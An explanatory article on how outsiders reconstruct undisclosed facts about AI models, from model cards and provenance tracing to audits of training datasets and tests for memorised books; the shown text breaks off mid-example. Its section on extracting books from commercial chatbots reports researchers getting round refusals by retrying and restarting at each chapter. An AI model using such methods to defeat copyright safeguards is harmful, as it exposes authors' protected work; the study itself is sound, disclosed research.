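# How outsiders document AI models that their developers did not describe

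## What is missing when a model is released without documentation?

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. A computer sets the weights by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data. A person who opens the file cannot directly see where the data came from, who chose it, or which tasks the model does badly. Developers should supply that information in a model card, a document that accompanies the model and states its origin, data, uses, performance and limits. Many publish no card, or one with little in it. Researchers, journalists and auditors then try to establish the missing facts from public files, the model's answers, and the weights if they can download them.

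Sometimes an outsider writes the model card. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of AI models, hosts BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Its card, *BERT base model (cased)*, has a disclaimer near the top: "The team releasing BERT did not write a model card for this model". Hugging Face's own staff wrote it. The same disclaimer appears on *BERT base model (uncased)*, the card for a version that ignores capital letters. In August 2022 that version was the top-ranked model on the site, with more than 22 million downloads a month, as Bhat, Coursey and colleagues noted in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023). They came across at least four cards that Hugging Face staff had written on behalf of a model's creators. OpenAI's team did write a card for GPT-2, which it released in 2019, and Hugging Face staff only completed it,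 according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page.

Hugging Face has also asked the public to help through a forum page, *About the Model cards category*, which invites users to suggest a card for a model that is not theirs. A third party can copy what is already public about a model but cannot supply what its developers never wrote down. Hugging Face could describe BERT because BERT's developers had published a paper and their code.

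### From raw text to a released model

BERT's model card is a good guide to how a language model is made, because it covers the steps roughly in order.

The developer starts by collecting text. For BERT this was BookCorpus (11,038 unpublished books) and English Wikipedia without its lists, tables and headers. Developers today draw on much more, including web pages, text they license from publishers, their users' conversations, and text that other models wrote. A model card should identify these sources and describe any filtering. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* calls for only a sentence or two on the training data, ideally with a link to fuller documentation of the dataset.

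A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The card should identify the tokenizer, because the model can process text only after the tokenizer has split it.

Pretraining comes next, and it is the long and expensive part. The weights start as more or less random numbers. The training program hides some of the text, has the model guess what is missing, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. BERT's training program hid 15% of the tokens at a time, while GPT-2 guesses each token from the ones before it. BERT's run took one million of these steps, with 256 sequences of text per step, on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The model card should include all of this, along with the number of weights and the energy the run consumed.

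Most users want a model for something more specific than predicting words, so somebody trains it further on a smaller dataset, such as labelled customer reviews. This is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is the base model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model and publish the result, which others can fine-tune again. Each new model's card should identify its base model as well as the new data, because a base model's defects pass to the models fine-tuned from it. When Hugging Face staff had BERT complete a sentence about a man's job, its top predictions were lawyer, waiter and cop. For a woman, they were nurse, waitress and maid. BERT's card warns that every fine-tuned version will share this bias, but the warning helps users only if they know their model is based on BERT.

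A developer releases a model either by publishing its weights, which makes it an open-weight model, or by keeping them private and letting people use the model through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests). The model card, a document that describes the model, should then set out the licence, the intended uses, the uses to avoid, and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. "Factors" are the groups of people and the conditions, such as lighting or type of camera, that might change how well the model works. Mitchell and her colleagues asked developers to report results for each group separately, because a good average can hide bad results for some groups.

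### How much is missing

In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) examined more than 800,000 models on Hugging Face and found that at least 36% of them, about 290,000, had no model card. They used a language model, Llama 3, to read the other 510,000 or so cards, and about 35% of those contained nothing useful about the model from which training had started. In total, about 60% of models had either no card or an uninformative one. Many of the cards classed as informative gave only the original ancestor and left out the model's immediate parent. After checking 500 cards by hand, the team estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones identified the parent, or about one model in five overall.

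In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models from the same site and found a card for 67.04% of them. About a third had none, which is close to the 36% in the previous year's smaller count.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) states in one place that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lack a card, and in another that over 50% lack one. Neither number matches the 2024 breakdown, although Horwitz and Hoshen worked on both papers. The most likely explanation is that the atlas paper repeated the earlier 60% figure without noting that it included models with uninformative cards. About a third is the better estimate for models with no card at all. Consistent with the earlier work, the atlas paper also reports that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent and fewer than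 15% report accuracy.

A survey that only checks whether a model has a card would count even cards that contain almost no information. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the median card is about 238 words long and the shortest is 11 characters. They also found that as people fine-tune models and republish them, the cards get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. For example, Hugging Face hosts a model with 6.74 billion weights whose card came from such a template and reads "[More Information Needed]" in the fields for developer, model type, language, licence and base model.

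Bhat and colleagues examined the content of 132 documents: 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 ordinary model descriptions not presented as model cards. They checked each document against 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from the 2019 proposal. For 18 of the questions, fewer than half of the documents covered the point. Only 32% mentioned situations in which people should not use the model, 35% discussed bias or ethics in any way, and under 10% gave measurements to support that discussion. The most downloaded models on Hugging Face were no better documented than less popular ones. 45 of the documents linked to an academic paper without summarising it, which is of limited help to users who are not researchers. The sample is small and a few years old, and the questions tested only whether a topic appeared, so a "yes" could mean one vague or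 mistaken sentence.

All of these surveys cover public repositories, where many uploads are hobby projects or leftovers from a course, but large companies also leave much undisclosed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford, scores them on 100 points of disclosure, from data sources and energy use to whistleblower protection. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed especially little about their training data and the computing power used for training, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

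The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the drop is hard to read, because the team rewrote the list of points for 2025 and made several of them stricter. Companies also cooperated less: 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, against 74% the year before. The breakdown in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is more telling than the average. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points at all for information about the model itself, a group of four questions that includes its size and architecture and which other models it derives from. (The test is strict, since a company earns the basic point only by disclosing every item on it.)

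Publishing the weights does not fix this. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release open-weight models, scored 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Exceptions exist outside that group, including a Swiss public consortium, cited by Mozilla, that released weights, data and training code together.

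Outsiders also write cards for the big commercial models, but there the aim is to address inconsistent reporting. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) complain that readers cannot compare laboratories' results because the laboratories often run different tests, or the same test with different versions, tools and settings. Their answer, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, is a set of 28 trading cards for frontier models in a common format. The format makes gaps in the reporting easier to spot, though the facts still come largely from what the laboratories chose to publish.

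### Unwritten, withheld or false

A field in the documentation may be blank because nobody recorded the information or because the developer is withholding it. A completed field can also be wrong. These three problems need different remedies, and the surveys above mostly cannot distinguish them.

Plain neglect is common, even among professionals. The page for *gpt2-wikitext2*, a model under Hugging Face's own account, shows the words "No model card". Another model, Hugging Face's *LiSA*, has an empty card file, though the site listed 100 public apps as using it. Several of those apps have names such as AICoverGen and AIVoiceCloning. If the model does imitate a voice, anyone would first want to know whose recordings it was trained on. The uploader may well remember, but the facts about models like this can also be lost for good because no one kept a record.

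Withholding is easiest to prove when a company used to publish the figure. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6.00 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and gave ranges for energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, according to Wan and colleagues, but was still among the top three scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In other cases, the company has said openly that it is withholding information. When the index began, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) cited OpenAI as a company that had clearly stated it would not be transparent.

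The harm from withholding documentation is easiest to see when a developer publishes some. Online platforms look for new images of child sexual abuse with classifiers, which are models that sort images into categories. Very few such classifiers have been available, and their makers published little about how well they worked. In November 2026 OpenAI released one with a card giving evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that people in the field had the information they needed to use such a system as effectively as possible for the first time. Mitchell, who led the 2019 proposal, co-wrote the paper. When a developer has the facts, pressure or law can lead it to disclose them, and the European Union and California have begun to require some disclosure.

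False statements are the hardest to count, because a survey that relies on model cards has to assume they are accurate. The best large-scale evidence concerns licences. Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of parent models with those of the models fine-tuned from them and found a drift from restrictive terms towards permissive ones, for example from Meta's Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use. They note that these changes sometimes depart from the parent model's terms. A person who downloads such a model may believe they have a permission that the uploader had no right to give. The study did not examine the legality of each case, and a wrong label is not evidence of intent, since many uploaders probably never read the original licence.

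A card can also accurately describe a model other than the one it is attached to. The text of Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)*, including its disclaimer, appears on the page of a model whose name suggests a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. The weights may be BERT's, but nobody can tell from the card. An outsider who suspects that a card is false or misplaced needs evidence that does not come from the uploader.

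### What an outsider can get at

The amount of independent evidence available depends on access. Outsiders can inspect the weights of an open-weight model directly, which engineers call white-box access. If the model is behind a chatbot or an API, they can only send inputs and read the outputs, which is called black-box access. In both cases there may also be public files, such as papers, code, datasets, and the metadata on a model's page (short labels for licence, language, base model and so on).

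For models in public repositories, Horwitz and colleagues list metadata, architecture and weights as the main sources of information. The quality of the metadata depends on the person who entered it. Architecture, the layout of the network, is limited evidence of a model's origin because unrelated models can share it. For example, DINO, MAE and CLIP are image models with separate origins and the same layout. The weights are always present and nobody has to fill them in, which is why much of the research on where models come from relies on them. They are a poor source for some other facts, such as the hardware used for training.

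| What an outsider wants to know | Public files | Weights | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Good, where the developer published or identified the datasets | Partial evidence about particular works and the rough mix | Partial evidence, mostly from passages the model has memorised |
| Base model | Good, if the uploader filled in the field correctly | Strong evidence, by comparison with candidate models | Clues |
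| Size | Good, where configuration files are public | Exact count | Rough estimate at best |
| Training hardware | Papers and company statements | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Abilities | The developer's own test results | Any test, including tests after further training | Any test that the service allows |

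## What can be pieced together from public files and datasets?

Developers who describe how they built a model rarely do so in one place. The technical report may cover the stages of training, while a dataset's page identifies the model that generated part of the data and the training scripts list the files the developer actually used. Getting a full account requires reading all of these and matching them up.

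The evidence is scattered across different kinds of sources. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) collected 9,112 links between models or datasets and whatever went into making them. Technical reports were the only source for 30.5% of the links, training code for 23.5%, and Hugging Face cards for 7.3%. A third of the links appeared in more than one kind of source. The paper on Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), for example, describes one set of training examples only in general terms, but the file names in a training script show that some of them came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

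### Following the records upstream

The team collected the links with ModSleuth, a program they released in June 2026. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in four steps.

1. ModSleuth gathers the official documents of a release, such as technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts. It ignores what third parties have written.
2. It lists every relevant model and dataset in the documents, word for word, and then works out what each name refers to. This is harder than it sounds. "Olmo 3 32B" could mean any of several checkpoints, so ModSleuth records the family, size and training stage separately and goes no further than the source allows.
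3. It reads the documents again and links each model or dataset to the ones used in making it. Every link needs a plain description and a supporting passage. If sources disagree, ModSleuth flags the conflict for an audit, and a person decides the cases that remain.
4. It repeats the process for each model and dataset it has found, then for theirs, and so on. For one version of Olmo 3 this went eight levels deep and produced 409 ancestors.

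Adhikesaven and colleagues tested ModSleuth on four releases with unusually good documentation: Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and DR Tulu, an Ai2 model for research questions. They had no complete list of links to compare the results against, because many hours of manual work on a single model had not come close to producing one. Instead, they counted the links that a checker could confirm from the cited sources. ModSleuth found 1,060 such links, while the best alternative, GPT-5.5 Pro working from a single prompt, found 314.

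Nearly all of that lead comes from the two releases with the most complicated training, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 links and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46. The checker was also a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from one family therefore proposed and approved the links, and the team acknowledges that they may share blind spots. The count leaves out links that the checker refuted, so it doesn't show how often ModSleuth was wrong.

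A wider graph of everything upstream of the four releases, including links that ModSleuth found while investigating something else, has 1,654 links. Only 28 are weight lineage, meaning that a developer started from, merged or compressed another model's weights. Another 350 involve operations on the training data. In most of these, a model wrote, filtered or rewrote some of the data, or helped to remove test questions from it. Such operations leave little or no trace in the weights, so comparing weights would mostly miss them.

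One such chain leads from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to SmolLM3. Llama scored web pages for their educational value. Staff at Hugging Face then trained a classifier to imitate those scores, using a million of them, according to Hugging Face's *FineMath classifier*. They ran the classifier over a much larger collection of mathematical web pages and published those that scored at least 3 out of 5 as the FineMath dataset. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, and its model card lists the dataset but does not mention Llama. Along this route, Llama influenced which pages SmolLM3 learned from but wrote none of their text.

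This may matter legally, because Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this covers scores used to train a filter. It is also uncertain which licence applies, because a user's copy of the FineMath card on Hugging Face lists Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the scoring model. Meta's licence for version 3.1 allows output to be used to improve other models if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

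Other dependency chains are less certain. The main text of the DR Tulu paper attributes its training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions data from another Ai2 system, ScholarQA, whose code calls Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. A default setting is good evidence of what a developer used, though anyone running the code could have changed it. The team also spoke to some of the developers involved, who had not known about a few of the dependencies.

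### What counts as depending on another model

Whether SmolLM3 depends on Llama is partly a matter of definition. Adhikesaven and colleagues define a direct dependency as anything that affects a model's training or weights, including a filter and the data used to train that filter. They define an indirect dependency as something that influenced the developers' decisions without entering training, such as a model they used for evaluation or a method they explicitly borrowed. Ordinary citations and rival models that appear only in a comparison do not count.

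*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a much narrower definition, in which two models share provenance only if a chain of weight derivation connects them. Fine-tuning, merging, pruning and "formal" distillation all count, but training on text that another model wrote does not count by itself. This distinction is hard to apply because distillation also consists of training on another model's outputs. Chang, Shah and colleagues work for Cisco, which sells security products, and for a company called VAIL.

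The two definitions can lead to different answers about the same model. Chang and colleagues class NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano as "NVIDIA-native" because NVIDIA developed its base weights. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that variants of Nemotron 3 Nano were trained on mathematics problems written with the help of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chang and colleagues class such links as "model-mediated training influence", which they keep separate from weights, data, publisher, behaviour, and control over the running system.

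The narrow definition suits someone checking whether a model might have inherited a hidden backdoor with its weights. It also suits Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which compares weights. It helps little with a licence that restricts the use of outputs, and it may even be too narrow for security. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) showed that a model can pick up another model's behavioural traits from data with no apparent connection to those traits, at least when both started from the same base model. Readers cannot recover links that a developer leaves out, so the broad definition is the better default for a model card, provided that each entry states the kind of link so that readers can skip those they don't need.

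### When the files are silent

ModSleuth finds only the dependencies that somebody declared. It lists 465 upstream models and datasets for Nemotron 3 Super because NVIDIA published so much about it. If a developer published nothing about a model, ModSleuth would find no dependencies, and the model would look completely independent. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore warn against comparing models on these counts. A careless reader could easily conclude that the most open developers borrow the most.

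Programs that write model cards have the same problem. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, August 2026) tested one on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. All 48 already had long, detailed cards, which the team removed before giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any paper about the model. They told it to cite a source for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" wherever the files did not contain the answer.

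A jury of models judged 26 of the 48 cards fully correct and found between one and three faulty sections in each of the other 22. The jury included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards, and nobody checked the verdicts by hand. Most of the errors the jury found were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. In about a quarter of cases, Gemini had guessed, for instance by inferring a model's language specialism from its name. Sometimes the files conflicted. The paper on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper lists 80 channels for the audio input, while the configuration file for a later version lists 128.

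The program did well on technical matters. Twenty of the original cards had nothing about how developers had prepared the training data, compared with only 7 of the generated ones. It did worse on where the data came from. Only 3 of the original cards failed to identify any training datasets, compared with 17 of the generated ones. In those cases, the information had probably appeared only in the developer's card. Academic papers were the most important source by far. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, 17 of the resulting cards had nothing on training datasets.

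The models that most need a card are probably the hardest to document from public files. Toma and colleagues chose 48 of the best-documented models on the site, and only about half had a paper. A hobbyist's upload with an empty card usually has neither a paper nor much code. A program could save some work by reading the architecture and vocabulary size from the configuration files, but it could not supply facts that nobody recorded.

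A record of a model therefore needs a way to mark information as missing. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands runs the European Open Source AI Index, which does this for models whose makers call them open. Its method goes back to *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), which distinguished 14 dimensions of openness, including training data, code, licences and scientific papers. According to the index's *main-database*, contributors rate each dimension as open, partial or closed, link to the evidence and explain their reasons in a note. Anyone can propose a correction.

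The notes in the European Open Source AI Index are often blunt. On its page for Solar, a Korean model, the entry for the base model's data reads "Mistral has not disclosed anything about its training data" and links to a public discussion where readers can check. This is more useful than a blank entry because it records that somebody looked, and where.

The European Open Source AI Index is less careful elsewhere. In August 2026 its main table listed the base model as "unspecified" for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, "unknown" for xAI's Grok 2, and "Undisclosed" for Proton's Lumo. It is unclear whether these words mean different things. Earlier that year, the index's page on Kimi K2.5 listed the base model as "(undefined)" and had no text under training data. The August table also listed Solar's base model as "unspecified", although the model's own page had identified it in March as Mistral-7B-v0.1.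 A reader cannot tell from such an entry whether the developer refused to answer, there was no separate base model, or a contributor left the field unfinished.

Publishing a bad rating can also draw out information. Dingemanse (2025) called Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss privacy company Proton, the least open "open" assistant the index had listed. Within days Proton replied that Lumo was a service using several open models, rather than a model itself, and pointed to a list of four in its privacy policy. The index's team did not raise Lumo's rating. The only open code they could find was for Lumo's apps, and Proton had not published its system prompt or how Lumo chooses a model for each question, so users could not know which model had answered them.

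### Opening the datasets

Sometimes the public files include the training data. An auditor can then count what is in it, which is far more reliable than the statistical tests researchers use on secret data. The best-known audits of this kind date from 2021 to 2024.

BookCorpus, which made up roughly a quarter of BERT's training data, is an early case. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had collected it from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books, and said little about its contents. In 2021 Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote the missing documentation as a datasheet, which answers a standard set of questions about a dataset's origin and contents. They found that the 11,038 files contained only 7,185 different books. Romance was heavily over-represented, and many books carried copyright notices that should have ruled out redistribution. Hugging Face's page for the dataset now links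 to the datasheet. BERT's model card still describes the data as 11,038 unpublished books, although their authors had self-published them.

C4 is much larger, at about 156 billion tokens. Google built it from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to train its T5 language models. Google published the code for making C4 but not the finished dataset, so Ai2 recreated it and put it online. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They found that the largest single source was Google's patent site, where some of the text was machine-translated, and that C4 contained examples from benchmarks used to test language models. Google had also removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad words". This filter affected some groups much more than others, removing 42% of documents in African American English and about 6% of those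 in White American English. Dodge and his colleagues advised against using such word lists.

In April 2023, the *Washington Post*, with help from Ai2, ranked the roughly 15 million websites in C4 by how much text each had supplied. Patents, Wikipedia and the document-sharing site Scribd supplied the most. A notorious source of pirated e-books ranked 190th, and two sites that publish voter registration records were in the top 100. The newspaper added a search box so that website owners could look up their own sites. Over the following year, many sites restricted AI companies' crawlers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues estimated in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that new restrictions fully covered about 5% of C4's text and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. The *Post*'s analysis can explain only part of this change, since OpenAI announced its own crawler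 in the same period, with instructions for blocking it.

The overlap between training data and tests that Dodge's team found in C4 has since become harder to spot. In 2026 Adhikesaven and colleagues found that NVIDIA had trained Nemotron 3 Super on material derived from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and then reported the model's score on that benchmark as a headline result. A search for copied test questions might miss this overlap, because the material had gone through an intermediate dataset. For another of its models, NVIDIA had removed training examples drawn from the software projects in the benchmark.

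Books3, a collection of about 197,000 books, caused the most legal trouble. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released it in 2020, and the research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a larger public dataset. In February 2023, Meta listed Books3 among the sources of its first Llama model. That August, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that he had extracted book identifiers from the files and matched them to more than 170,000 titles. Most were under copyright, and the collection came from a pirate library. A Danish anti-piracy group had the main copy taken offline, and Hugging Face also disabled access.

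By then, authors had already sued Meta, relying on its own disclosure. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it no longer listed its datasets, though it did not give the lawsuit as the reason. A judge ruled for Meta on the training claim in June 2025, largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In September 2025, two authors sued Apple over its OpenELM models. Apple had disclosed that it used RedPajama, a public dataset that contained Books3, so the authors' argument relies on the same kind of chain that ModSleuth traces. Also in 2025, EleutherAI released a replacement for the Pile made up of openly licensed and public-domain text.

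The most serious findings came from LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion links to captioned images. The German non-profit LAION assembled it from Common Crawl, and Stability AI and others trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for images of child sexual abuse. Most researchers cannot legally view such images, so he used software that compares an image's digital signature with those of known abuse images, and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. He reported 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. These are minimum figures, because many links no longer worked and signatures mostly catch images already known to the authorities.

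LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. At about the same time, Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Thiel had singled out, off its Hugging Face page. The company described this as routine retirement of old research models. None of this affected the copies of the model and the dataset that people had already downloaded.

Newer audits have found similar problems in other image collections. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong and colleagues examined a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The sample contained thousands of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, as well as more than 800 job applications. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers had used for years to train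 nudity detectors.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, examined dataset licences. For *A Large-Scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues traced more than 1,800 text datasets for fine-tuning to their original sources. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. The licences that the sites did state were wrong more than half of the time, and often more permissive than the creator had intended. By reading the original papers and repositories, the group cut the share without a known licence to about 30%. They published the results as a searchable tool that lets developers filter datasets by permitted use.

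A later audit by the group covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Under a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content across all of them came from sources with their own restrictions. Adhikesaven and colleagues cite two newer studies that reach similar conclusions. In *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), Kim and colleagues argued that judging a dataset's legal risk requires tracing how people redistributed it as well as reading its licence. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt and colleagues found that datasets and models labelled as permissively licensed often lack the licence text and notices that should accompany them.

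## Was a particular work in the training data?

Anyone can search C4 or Books3 for a particular book, but most developers now keep their training data private. An author who wants to know whether a company used their novel therefore has to test the model. They can check whether it reproduces the text, or measure whether it predicts the text unusually well, which is called membership inference. A long reproduced passage is close to proof, but models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. Membership inference gives a score for any text, but for most texts the score is little better than chance at showing whether the model was trained on them.

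### When a model reproduces a book

A model's weights can store a passage from the training data well enough for the model to reproduce it almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In the usual test, an auditor takes 100 tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for success. The chance that the model generates the whole continuation is the product of its chances of getting each token right:

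P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Suppose a model gave every correct token a 90% chance, which is far better than models manage on unfamiliar prose. It would still get 50 tokens in a row right only about once in 200 tries, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated P in 14 models for passages from 200 books. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as memorised if P was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of roughly 87% per token. The books came from Books3, which EleutherAI used to train its Pythia models and Meta used to train Llama.

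Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the major exception. Its memorised passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and 49% of *The Alchemist*. Starting from only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

They also checked for false positives by running the test on a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished training the model. Only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the threshold. The most likely passage of the novel's own text had odds of about 1 in 10 quadrillion.

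Another check used Phi-4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. The test flagged four short passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. A memorised passage therefore shows that the model was trained on those words, but they may have come from a website that quotes the book. That explanation is hard to believe when a model can reproduce most of a novel. Even then, the output doesn't show whether the developer bought the book or took it from a pirate library.

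Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders cannot see the probabilities and the companies add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They compared each model's output with the book and counted only nearly verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. They told the companies what they had found and waited 90 days before publishing.

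| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Did the team have to get round a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Harry Potter is an extreme case. Most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, though Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words. The table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the team used different settings for each. As a control, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, and the attempt failed on all four models.

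Recounting a book's story is much weaker evidence that a model was trained on the book than reproducing its text. When Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but no passage matched the novel closely enough to count, so the score was zero. Some authors who sued OpenAI in 2023 offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) that a model could write such summaries after training on Wikipedia and reviews.

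Tracing ideas back to a source is difficult even with a list of candidate documents. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier of Microsoft built a program that ranks documents by how likely they are to support a model's answer. On a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, it placed the right article in its top ten only about 52% of the time, the best result of any method they tried.

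### When a model does not

A model's failure to reproduce a book is very weak evidence that the book was not in its training data. EleutherAI trained Pythia 12B on Books3, which contains the first Harry Potter novel, but the passages that Pythia would reproduce at least once in 100 tries make up just 0.4% of the novel. Books3 also contains *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues found almost none of it in any model they tested, including Llama 3.1 70B, so a test that relied on reproduction would have cleared Meta as well as EleutherAI.

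The result also depends on how hard the auditor tries. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of lead-in, and nearly 80% when given 800. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of the Harry Potter book, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked, but not whether the text is in the weights.

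Averages hide how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. A company can truthfully cite that figure to show that memorisation is rare, even though the model contains J. K. Rowling's book.

### Scoring a text without reproducing it

Membership inference is meant to test for the many works that a model cannot recite. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a privacy problem. One of the paper's datasets contained hospital discharge records, and a person's presence in such a dataset is itself sensitive.

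For a language model, the simplest score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is a hint of membership. The auditor picks a threshold and flags every text whose loss falls below it.

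Some texts have a low loss simply because they are easy. Any decent model can predict a standard legal disclaimer. To correct for this, an auditor can subtract the loss that a different model, the reference model, has on the same text:

score = loss under the suspect model − loss under the reference model

A strongly negative score means the suspect model predicts the text better than its difficulty would explain. The correction works only if the reference model did not train on the text, which is hard to ensure because developers collect many of the same web pages.

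Researchers judge such a test by its true-positive rate, the share of training texts it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of other texts it flags. A stricter threshold reduces both. Researchers often summarise the trade-off as the AUC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen outside text. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

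Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on the Pythia models. Pythia suits this purpose because EleutherAI published its training data and set aside some comparable text. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code. One reason is that developers train large models on enormous datasets and typically go through them about once, so a single document has little effect on the model.

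Another reason is that text outside the training data can overlap with text inside it. In the Wikipedia articles that EleutherAI had set aside, more than 30% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data. The tests were also sensitive to exact wording. After the team replaced one random token in a training passage, the loss test never flagged the passage, even though nearly all of it was unchanged.

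Tests can also give false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged data that merely resembled something in the training set. They imagined an auditor presenting a positive result in court. The accused company could discredit it by running the same test on similar items it had never trained on and showing the judge how many tested positive.

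### A test that detects dates

In 2023 and 2024 several research groups reported much better results, with AUCs above 0.7. To measure accuracy they needed texts they knew were not in the training data, and the easy choice was anything written after the model's training ended. That choice is misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. An auditor has a model trained in 2022 and flags any article whose loss is below some threshold.

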